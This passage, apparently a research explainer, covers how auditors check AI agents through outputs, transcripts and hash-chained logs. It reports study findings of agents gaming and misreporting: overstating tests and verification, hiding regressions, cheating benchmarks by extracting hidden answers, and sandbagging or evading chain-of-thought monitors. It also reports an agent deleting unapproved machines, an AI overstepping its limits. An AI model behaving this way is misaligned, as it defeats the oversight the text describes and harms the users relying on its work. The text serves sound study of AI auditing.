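# Evidence for auditing AI agents: outputs, transcripts and tamper-evident logs

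## What an auditor receives and who wrote it

Auditing an AI agent means checking its work afterward, usually from records. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools (programs that read files, run commands, search the web or send messages), together with the software that runs it. That software, called the *harness* or scaffold, passes messages between the model and its tools, and in most systems it also records what happened. A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final output.

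An auditor is rarely present during an agent's run. The auditor may receive the *output*, which is the result the run leaves behind, such as a code change or a document. Other possible evidence is a *transcript*, which lists the messages, tool calls and tool results in order, or a *tamper-evident log*, which makes later changes to its entries detectable but does not prevent them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Zhao wants every such claim to specify its records and their writers before anyone checks it, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

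### How a run produces evidence

A language model produces text. It cannot open a file or run a test. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and other software carries the request out and returns the result. A run is a loop built on that exchange:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a *tool call*, which contains the name of a tool, the arguments for it and an identifier.
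3. The harness runs the tool and collects what comes back.
4. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again, with the tool result added at the end.
5. The loop repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. That last reply is normally the *agent's report*, its own closing account of what it did and checked.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same sequence. In both companies' formats, each result includes the identifier of the call that produced it, so a reader can match results to calls when the model makes several at once.

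Some tools run outside the harness. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers and writes the results itself, and it may complete several searches before the harness receives anything. Outside services can also keep their own records of an action. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a firm's agent sends an email, and the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway that delivers the message each log it separately.

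Harnesses vary a good deal in what they do and what they store. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. They give the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. Some store a run as a flat list of messages, and others as a persistent database of events. Rombaut also counted seven strategies for *compaction*, which shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model to take in.

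Compaction matters to an auditor because the stored transcript can differ from the text the model received. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in the coding agent cline. Its harness cut four long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model, but stored the full text. A reviewer of those records could fault the model for ignoring lines it never received.

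### One run and its records

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a billing program. The program crashes when it works out the due date of an invoice issued on 31 January, because it looks for 31 February. The agent changes two files and reports that all tests pass.

The output is the code change. Lines with a minus sign are the old text and lines with a plus sign the new (import lines left out):

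```
billing/dates.py
-   return d.replace(month=d.month + 1)
+   last = monthrange(d.year, d.month + 1)[1]
+   return d.replace(month=d.month + 1, day=min(d.day, last))

billing/invoice.py
-   due = issued.replace(month=issued.month + 1)
+   due = add_month(issued)
```

The transcript covers the route to that change:

| Entry | Content | Source of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Repair the failing test in `tests/test_dates.py` | developer |
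| Call 1 | run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | model |
| Result 1 | 1 failed, 5 passed: day is out of range for month | test program |
| Call 2 | edit `billing/dates.py` | model |
| Result 2 | file saved | editing tool |
| Call 3 | edit `billing/invoice.py` | model |
| Result 3 | file saved | editing tool |
| Call 4 | run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | model |
| Result 4 | 6 passed | test program |
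| Agent's report | Fixed the due-date calculation in two files. All tests pass. | model |

Real transcripts hold the same material but are harder to read. Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format* specifies a text file with a session header line followed by one line per message. Microsoft's *Trajectory Format* puts the prompt, the events, the agent's closing text and the location of the working files in one file.

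A log entry for call 4 could look like this:

```
{"run": "r-118", "seq": 4, "time": "2026-10-05T14:02:31Z",
 "call_id": "call-4", "tool": "run_command",
 "args": "pytest tests/test_dates.py", "exit_code": 0,
 "result_sha256": "7be1...c4", "prev": "a90f...12"}
```

An exit code of 0 means the test program finished without a failure. The field `result_sha256` holds a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the result text that changes if the text changes. The entry doesn't contain the words "6 passed", so an auditor reads them in the transcript and uses the hash to confirm that they match what the harness logged. The field `prev` holds the previous entry's hash, which links the entries into a hash chain.

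The last column of the transcript table gives the source of the words, but in every row the harness put them in the file. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, including all 13 of Rombaut's, and found that only the harness writes the record in each. Three of the 16 keep an append-only log, but the harness writes that too. A language model examined the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each verdict; a model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16. Two human annotators rechecked other properties of the frameworks but not this one, so the finding rests on the models' readings and on citations that anyone can look up.

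A record written by a single writer can still contain text from several sources. Dai and colleagues label each passage of a record by its author. They class the agent's own words as *narration*, tool output that the harness filed as a second type, and text from a party outside the harness as a third. In one of their real records, from a small coding agent called mini-swe-agent, a tool output confirms that a test file was unchanged. The agent's next message, which is narration, opens with "All checks pass". The tool output gives a reader evidence besides the agent's own claim, though it also comes through the harness.

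In the billing run, "6 passed" is tool output and "All tests pass" is narration. Some records contain almost nothing but narration. In one set of experiments, Dai and colleagues ran the coding agent aider 28 times, and it never executed a shell command, so the transcripts contain no test output.

### Four things that can be wrong

The result is a repaired billing program that still crashes on any invoice issued in December, because `d.month + 1` is then 13, but all six tests in the file pass. A careful reader can find this fault in the code change without knowing anything about the run.

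The output doesn't show how the agent produced it. A coding agent could upload real customer invoices to a public website to check its arithmetic, and its code change would be identical to one made without the upload. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) treats the transcript and the outcome (the final state of the environment) as separate things to grade. Its sample test for a coding agent combines software tests on the result with a check that the agent opened the relevant source files and ran the tests.

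What counts as a fault in how an agent carried out a task depends on the standard used to judge it. Anthropic mentions a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy. The model failed the evaluation as written, but Anthropic thought it had served the customer better.

**The agent's account.** The agent ran one test file with six tests and reported that all tests pass. If the project has 212 tests, the report goes well beyond what the agent checked, though it might still be true. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the question is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

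The transcript may be incomplete or false, which can hide faults in the steps the agent took and in its account of the work. An auditor can check the result by rerunning the tests on the changed files, but cannot reliably reproduce the run, because a model given the same task twice may take different steps.

Dai and colleagues name three ways a record can be wrong. Suppose the agent ran all 212 tests after its edits and one failed.

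- An *omission* leaves an entry out: the transcript lacks the full test run and goes straight from the edits to the six passing tests.
- A *rewrite* changes an entry: the full test run is there, but its result reads "212 passed".
- A *fabrication* adds an entry for something that never happened. Here the agent would have run only the six tests, and the transcript would contain a full run with a clean result.

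Financial auditors have long asked two separate questions about a set of books, and Zhao applies both to agents. *Occurrence* is whether the recorded events took place, and *completeness* is whether the books contain every event. A fabricated entry fails on occurrence, an omission fails on completeness, and a rewritten entry fails on both, because the true entry is missing and a false one replaces it. *Integrity* is a separate property, which means that entries have not changed since someone wrote them. A hash chain concerns only integrity, so an intact chain can contain an entry that was false from the start.

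A transcript can mislead without anyone intending it to. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found omissions caused by this rejection, or by a similar one for faulty arguments, in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5. The transcripts looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they kept a separate record outside the harness. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked this way, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader who has only the transcript can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

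### How to score a reviewer

A *reviewer* is a person or model that reads a record to judge a run. Researchers test a reviewer by mixing faulty cases with sound ones and counting how many of each the reviewer flags.

Suppose a reviewer reads the records of 100 runs, 20 faulty and 80 sound, and flags 16 of the faulty runs and 8 of the sound ones. The *hit rate*, also called recall, detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of faulty cases flagged, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of sound cases flagged, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

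Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate is much use alone, because a reviewer who flags every record has a hit rate of 100%. In the *Hearsay* tests, one model reader flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones.

Some reviewers give a degree of suspicion instead of a yes or no. Their hit rate and false-alarm rate then depend on the threshold the researcher sets for flagging a case. *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Suppose a reviewer rates two faulty runs 9 and 4, and three sound runs 6, 3 and 1. The faulty run has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs (4 against 6 is the exception), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and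 perfect ranking gives 1. An auditor can't tell from a high AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect once someone sets a threshold and acts on it.

*F1* combines the hit rate with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are faulty:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

In the example of 100 runs, the reviewer flagged 24, of which 16 were faulty. Precision is 0.67, the hit rate is 0.80 and F1 is about 0.73. If faults were rarer, with 20 among 1,000 runs, an equally good reviewer would still catch 16 but would also flag 98 of the 980 sound runs. Precision would drop to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24, while the hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC would stay the same.

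Zhao gives a real case of this dependence, from a test of software rules that flag agents whose settings grant more access than the task needs. The test covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. A rule that flags every configuration scores an F1 of 0.154 on one source and 0.763 on another, only because the share of faulty configurations differs. An F1 of 0.7 can therefore be good or poor, depending on what flagging everything would score on the same cases.

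## What the final output and the agent's report can show

The output is usually the easiest evidence to review because it is shorter than a transcript and a reviewer can test it without knowing how the agent made it. The agent's report is often even shorter, but it is a separate kind of evidence.

### Checking the result

A reviewer who has only the output can compare it with the specification or a known answer, or run tests on it. How much each check proves depends on how much of the requirement it covers. For example, the billing program's six tests miss its crash on December invoices. A reviewer who ran the due-date function on every day of one year would quickly find the crash without a transcript.

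Tests that an agent chooses for itself are weak evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents work on a program in successive stages, compares the agents' own tests with hidden ones. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a reviewer could learn almost nothing from seeing that an agent's own tests passed. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden ones.

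Tests from another source also leave things out. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, agents repair bugs in real software projects and tests decide whether each repair passes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the research group METR, which found that project maintainers would refuse to merge nearly half of the passing repairs. Many of the problems concerned readability and the project's coding standards. Both are visible in the code, so a more careful review of the output would have caught them.

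### What a correct result can hide

An agent that delivers a correct result may have taken a shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from published evaluations. Some agents working on SWE-bench found later versions of the code in the project's history, so they could copy the repair instead of writing it. Web-browsing agents found a benchmark's dataset on a public site and copied the answers. Agents in other programming tests returned hard-coded solutions. The project's owner may not mind a copied repair, because it still works, but it matters to anyone measuring the agent's skill. A hard-coded solution can break when the input changes, and a reviewer can catch it by reading the code or trying new inputs.

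*Side effects* are changes outside the output. The system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a user who authorized the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others without asking and killed active processes. It later acknowledged that unsaved work may have been lost. The example comes from OpenAI's automated monitoring of use by its own staff, and OpenAI says the absolute rate of such behavior is low.

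A reviewer who inspected every machine afterward could discover that damage, but other breaches leave nothing to inspect. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which web agents had to follow a written policy, including rules about when to involve the user. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. If an agent places the right order without asking for a required confirmation, the order looks the same as one the user confirmed.

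*Discarded failures* are unsuccessful attempts that the agent left out. If an agent tries 20 settings and delivers only the best score, a reader can't tell how much luck contributed to it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, describes a real case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, but its own development record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also didn't report four regressions (results that had got worse) in the version it delivered.

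The output doesn't show which checks the agent made, either. In another case from OpenAI's monitoring, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it had done neither. After the user challenged it, the model found that its script had assigned the expected value instead of computing it, so the number in the draft would have looked right to a reader.

### Why pass-or-fail scores mislead

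Most agent benchmarks reduce the output further, to a pass or a fail. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such scores aren't credible unless someone also analyzes the logs, by which they mean the inputs, steps and outputs of each run. They have three reasons:

- A score can misrepresent what the agent is able to do. Shortcuts inflate it, while broken tasks and missing tools deflate it. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages.
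- An accurate score can still be a poor guide to real use. The unmergeable SWE-bench repairs are one example, and web agents that get stuck on pop-ups are another.
- A score can conceal dangerous or costly actions. An agent that fails through a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the project's code both receive a fail.

Their worked example is τ-Bench Airline, which tests an agent on airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a policy document. They had two language models search the logs of runs from 13 models for faulty tasks, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. A separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50.

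The pass^5 score estimates the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies an average of 1.6% on the removed tasks, so the agents almost never passed them reliably.

This is strong evidence that scores can mislead, but weaker evidence that only logs can reveal when they do. A reviewer could check the benchmark's own files and find a wrong name in the database or an answer key that breaks the stated policy. One of the researchers' first clues was a success rate below 5%, which is outcome data.

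They also looked at 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. An improper refund would show up in the airline's database, so a reviewer of the full output could find it, but the pass-or-fail score treats it the same as a harmless failure.

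METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) is the clearest numerical case. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for it. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

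METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest figure is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

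Someone who had only the final submissions couldn't choose between the three rows, because a solution copied from hidden source code can look just like an honest one. Even the lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, since any cheating run it missed would count as a success and raise the estimate.

### How much of a run the report covers

An agent's report can provide some information that the output lacks, such as which tests the agent ran, but the agent decides what to include.

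Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of a run reaches the reader this way. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. For each session they compared the plan the agent had stated, the tool calls in the log, and the agent's final message. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing. Their main measure is omission:

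omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim in the report refers to / all logged actions)

Across 5,115 sessions, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions behind it. Compared with the real logs, its lists had a mean F1 of 0.202.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four accurate claims about 59 actions give an omission of at least 0.93, and a list of four correct actions gives an F1 of only 0.13. A claim such as "updated all the callers" counts once even if it covers 20 edits. The study shows that a reader can't reconstruct a run from its report, but not that agents leave out the actions that matter most.

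Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift toward the original plan. Their index is the share of reported actions that appear in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than the log. For example, if an agent plans to read, write and execute, but actually reads, writes and writes again, it might report writing and then executing. The plan contains both reported actions in order and the log contains only one, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

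The median was zero across 2,327 sessions, but the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be positive. The index doesn't have to be positive when an agent abandons its plan, but the median was positive in the sessions that strayed furthest. An auditor should therefore be most careful with the report's order of events when the agent changed course.

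### How often the report is wrong

Neither omission nor drift measures whether individual claims are true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of those claims and the human coder only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. One claim the coder rejected was "All tests pass"; the agent had searched for text in the test files but never run a test program.

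*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer estimate from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work that preceded them, and another verified the labels. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every database command because each one came after a comment. The developer discovered this by testing the output, restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

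False claims about how much the agent checked are harder to catch that way. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. They counted a file as opened if the transcript contained even one distinctive line from it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. A language model then compared the agent's final response and saved report with the list of opened files. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

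The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have done a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Such a review would still list real defects, and a reader could not tell from it which files the agent had skipped.

Agents did better in other tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) studied four coding agents, and the author could read the tool calls of two. Both ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps, although the author confirmed 13 over-claims across the whole study. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small code projects that offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most never took the shortcut while reporting the job as done. Small tasks may leave an agent less to skip than a review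 of many files, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an error rate from one kind of work applies to another.

An admission of failure seems more reliable than a claim of success. The AgentSWE records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it gives an auditor a reason to check claims of success first.

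### A correct answer with a false claim of verification

An agent's report can be wrong about how the answer was checked even when the answer is right. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 runs of *deep-research agents*, which answer difficult questions through many rounds of searching and reading. Language models identified possible errors, and human experts confirmed or corrected them. A passage counted as an error if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer. Such errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in a right one.

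In one successful run, the main agent had to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. It delegated the search to a second agent, which named the historian Alexis Peri and reported seven matching talks. The transcript contains no tool calls by the second agent, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the claim, added that it had independently verified all the conditions, and gave the correct title.

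The missing tool calls don't prove that the second agent never searched, since a harness can fail to save what happened, as SWE-agent's did. But the transcript doesn't support the claim of verification, and a correct title doesn't show that the agent verified it.

A correct answer may also mislead a reviewer who has the transcript. Wang and colleagues asked several language models to mark the faulty passages in this run, and many of those given a simple instruction marked none. On a test set of 1,000 runs, all with errors, the best F1 from a simple instruction was 33.9%. The researchers' method, DRIFT, has a model list the agent's claims, look for evidence for each, and trace which later steps relied on them. It raised the best F1 to 54.9%, but the model still identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs.

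### When checking the output is enough

Output review is enough when the only question is whether the result is right and someone can easily check the whole result. If an agent claims to have found two factors of a large number, a reviewer can check the claim by multiplying them, whether the agent calculated the factors, guessed them or copied them from a website.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss a broader defense of output review, the principle that "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unexpected shortcut has still succeeded, and evaluators shouldn't dictate its method. They reply that an evaluation has to predict how the agent will behave in practice, and that an agent that succeeds in one setting may fail after a small change to the harness or environment. This is a good answer for benchmarks, but it applies less to a developer deciding whether to accept one code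 change, who only needs that change to work.

The developer has other reasons for caution. Complete checks are rare for real software, as the low pass rate on FeatureArc's hidden tests suggests. Even a complete check of the code wouldn't reveal an upload of customer invoices. However, Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reading transcripts can be expensive at scale and often relies on imperfect model readers.

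A developer can avoid some of that reading by restricting the agent before it starts. If the agent has no network access, no live customer data and no way to change the tests that check its work, far fewer harmful side effects are possible. The developer may then need only a thorough check of the code to accept the change. If the agent had network access and real invoices, the developer also has to find out what it did with them, even if the code is good.

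## How well people find errors in a full transcript

If an agent had network access and real invoices, its developer can check the transcript to see what the agent did with them. If the agent uploaded a file, the transcript should contain the tool call that sent it. A transcript can also show which tests the agent ran, which attempts failed, which web pages it opened and what it assumed when the instruction didn't specify something.

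A reader can find an error in the transcript only if the relevant step is there and the reader notices it. Neither is certain.

### What a full transcript can lack

In practice, a "full" transcript contains whatever the harness saved or the provider chose to show. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six deep-research agents, five of them commercial. The commercial agents generally had no structured logs that the researchers could afford to collect, so they rebuilt each run from the web page that a user sees. They treat the result only as a stand-in for the real process. They could trace how one error led to another for only three of the six agents, because the others didn't show enough of their plans or intermediate summaries.

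Delegated work can also be missing from a transcript. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed software practitioners about the agents they use. One said you can't really see what the sub-agents are doing or what instructions they have. Another had seen an agent's reasoning disappear from the screen once the final answer arrived.

A reviewer should therefore check what is missing from the transcript before reading it for errors. Some gaps are easy to spot, such as a tool call with no result, or a sub-agent that reports back but has no transcript of its own.

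### Reasoning text as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* is the part of a transcript that seems to explain why the agent did something. A provider may show it in full, show a summary or withhold it. Salerno and colleagues note that the reasoning a coding agent displays isn't necessarily its full chain of thought. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators the raw reasoning but, to protect its intellectual property, allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim snippets. The investigators paraphrased others, so readers have weaker evidence than the investigators had.

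Even complete reasoning text can be a poor guide to why an agent took an action. Like the agent's report, it is the agent's own account, and an agent might upload the invoices without mentioning them in its reasoning.

Reasoning text is most useful when it reveals a problem. If an agent writes that it will copy an answer from a public website, the reviewer knows where to look and has evidence that the copying was deliberate. But the agent may have taken a shortcut even if the text doesn't mention one.

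How much a clean chain of thought proves depends on how often the model writes down its misbehavior, which can differ between models. A 2025 paper co-authored by several OpenAI researchers described monitoring the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has lower *monitorability*, roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning, than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Its system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack.

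When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

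The results make clean reasoning text from Astra weaker evidence than the same text from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show that Astra's everyday reasoning is deceptive. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought.

Reasoning text may become even less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that reuses the same layers of the model to allow more computation between written words. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow Astra's example and extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. This is a prediction, but it gives auditors a reason to rely mainly on tool calls and their results, which remain readable however the model reasons.

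### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on human readers. The researchers ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. The interface shows the agent's plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, next to screenshots of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents.

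In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. The results were often wrong even so:

| Task | Finished attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

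In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six of the attempts and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

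The second study was closer to an audit, because participants judged finished runs. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. Each person reviewed nine answers to research questions, six of them wrong, and decided whether each was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. The full transcript was always available, together with one of three summaries that the researchers had prepared by hand:

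- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation* summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots.
- A *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
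| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

For some questions, the researchers also accepted "impossible to confirm" as a correct judgment. Each summary had its own questions, so the specification may have scored best partly because its questions were easier. Participants also took the longest with the specification and turned back to the original transcript most often when using it.

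The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Six of the 12 said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price or a misread page, and a flowchart leaves out the details that would reveal the error. But some participants found errors by looking at the process. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the question required.

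### More confidence, but no more errors found

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red X if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant passage of the transcript and the matching screenshot.

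Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary Magentic-UI display and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could search the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

The researchers report differences as *Hedges' g*, which measures the gap between two averages relative to how much the results vary. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the 95% interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

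| Measure | Ordinary display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

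Confidence rose more than accuracy, but only the interval in the last row excludes zero, and it barely does. With 12 participants and several comparisons, that result could be due to chance.

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments, 37 correct out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that both involved right answers, which participants wrongly rejected twice with the ordinary display and never with the new one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display, so the new interface didn't help them find more errors, though it may have helped them find errors faster.

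The new interface may also have removed a useful warning sign. With the ordinary display, participants were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted (3.64) than about the right ones (5.05). With the new interface, their confidence was almost the same for wrong (4.82) and right (4.71) answers. Rechecking the answers they feel unsure about helps reviewers find errors only if they are less sure about the wrong ones.

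Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have added to the false confidence. They prepared the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green check mark. A summary that takes its verdicts from the transcript repeats any mistakes in them but looks like an independent check.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest. Many confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. Gaps in the agent's research were especially hard to judge. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent had searched thoroughly. A transcript lists the sources an agent opened, but a reader needs some knowledge of the subject to see which others it should have opened.

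The participants were small groups from one type of workplace, checking answers to short research questions. They knew that their task was to judge whether each answer was correct, and several said they wouldn't make the same effort in everyday work. The 54% hit rate could therefore be higher than ordinary users would achieve, and lower than trained auditors would achieve with more time. However, there is some evidence that extra time and expertise may not help much. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people with full transcripts carried out 104 audits. Their AUROC for telling sabotaged research from honest research was only 0.59, not significantly better than chance.

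### The cost of reading everything

Zhan and colleagues give one of the few figures for how much work a complete reading takes. They had two annotators independently go through 20 runs of deep-research agents to test their automated evaluator, which looks for unsupported claims and misguided steps in such runs. Both annotators had master's degrees in computer science and experience in fact-checking. Software had already divided each run into about 155 actions and 286 claims, which makes about 8,800 items across the 20 runs.

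The annotators needed 10 to 20 seconds per item, or 25 to 50 person-hours for one pass through the 20 runs. That total matches one person judging 8,800 items, so two independent readers would presumably need twice as much time. One reader would need between 75 minutes and two and a half hours per run. Someone who used such an agent ten times a day would need 12 to 25 hours to check a day's runs, although the agent may finish each one in minutes.

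The annotators agreed closely before discussion, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This suggests that readers can apply the same standard when they judge one small item at a time, although two people who agree can both be wrong. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies, by contrast, had a few minutes to reach one verdict on a whole run.

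### Skimming and spot checks

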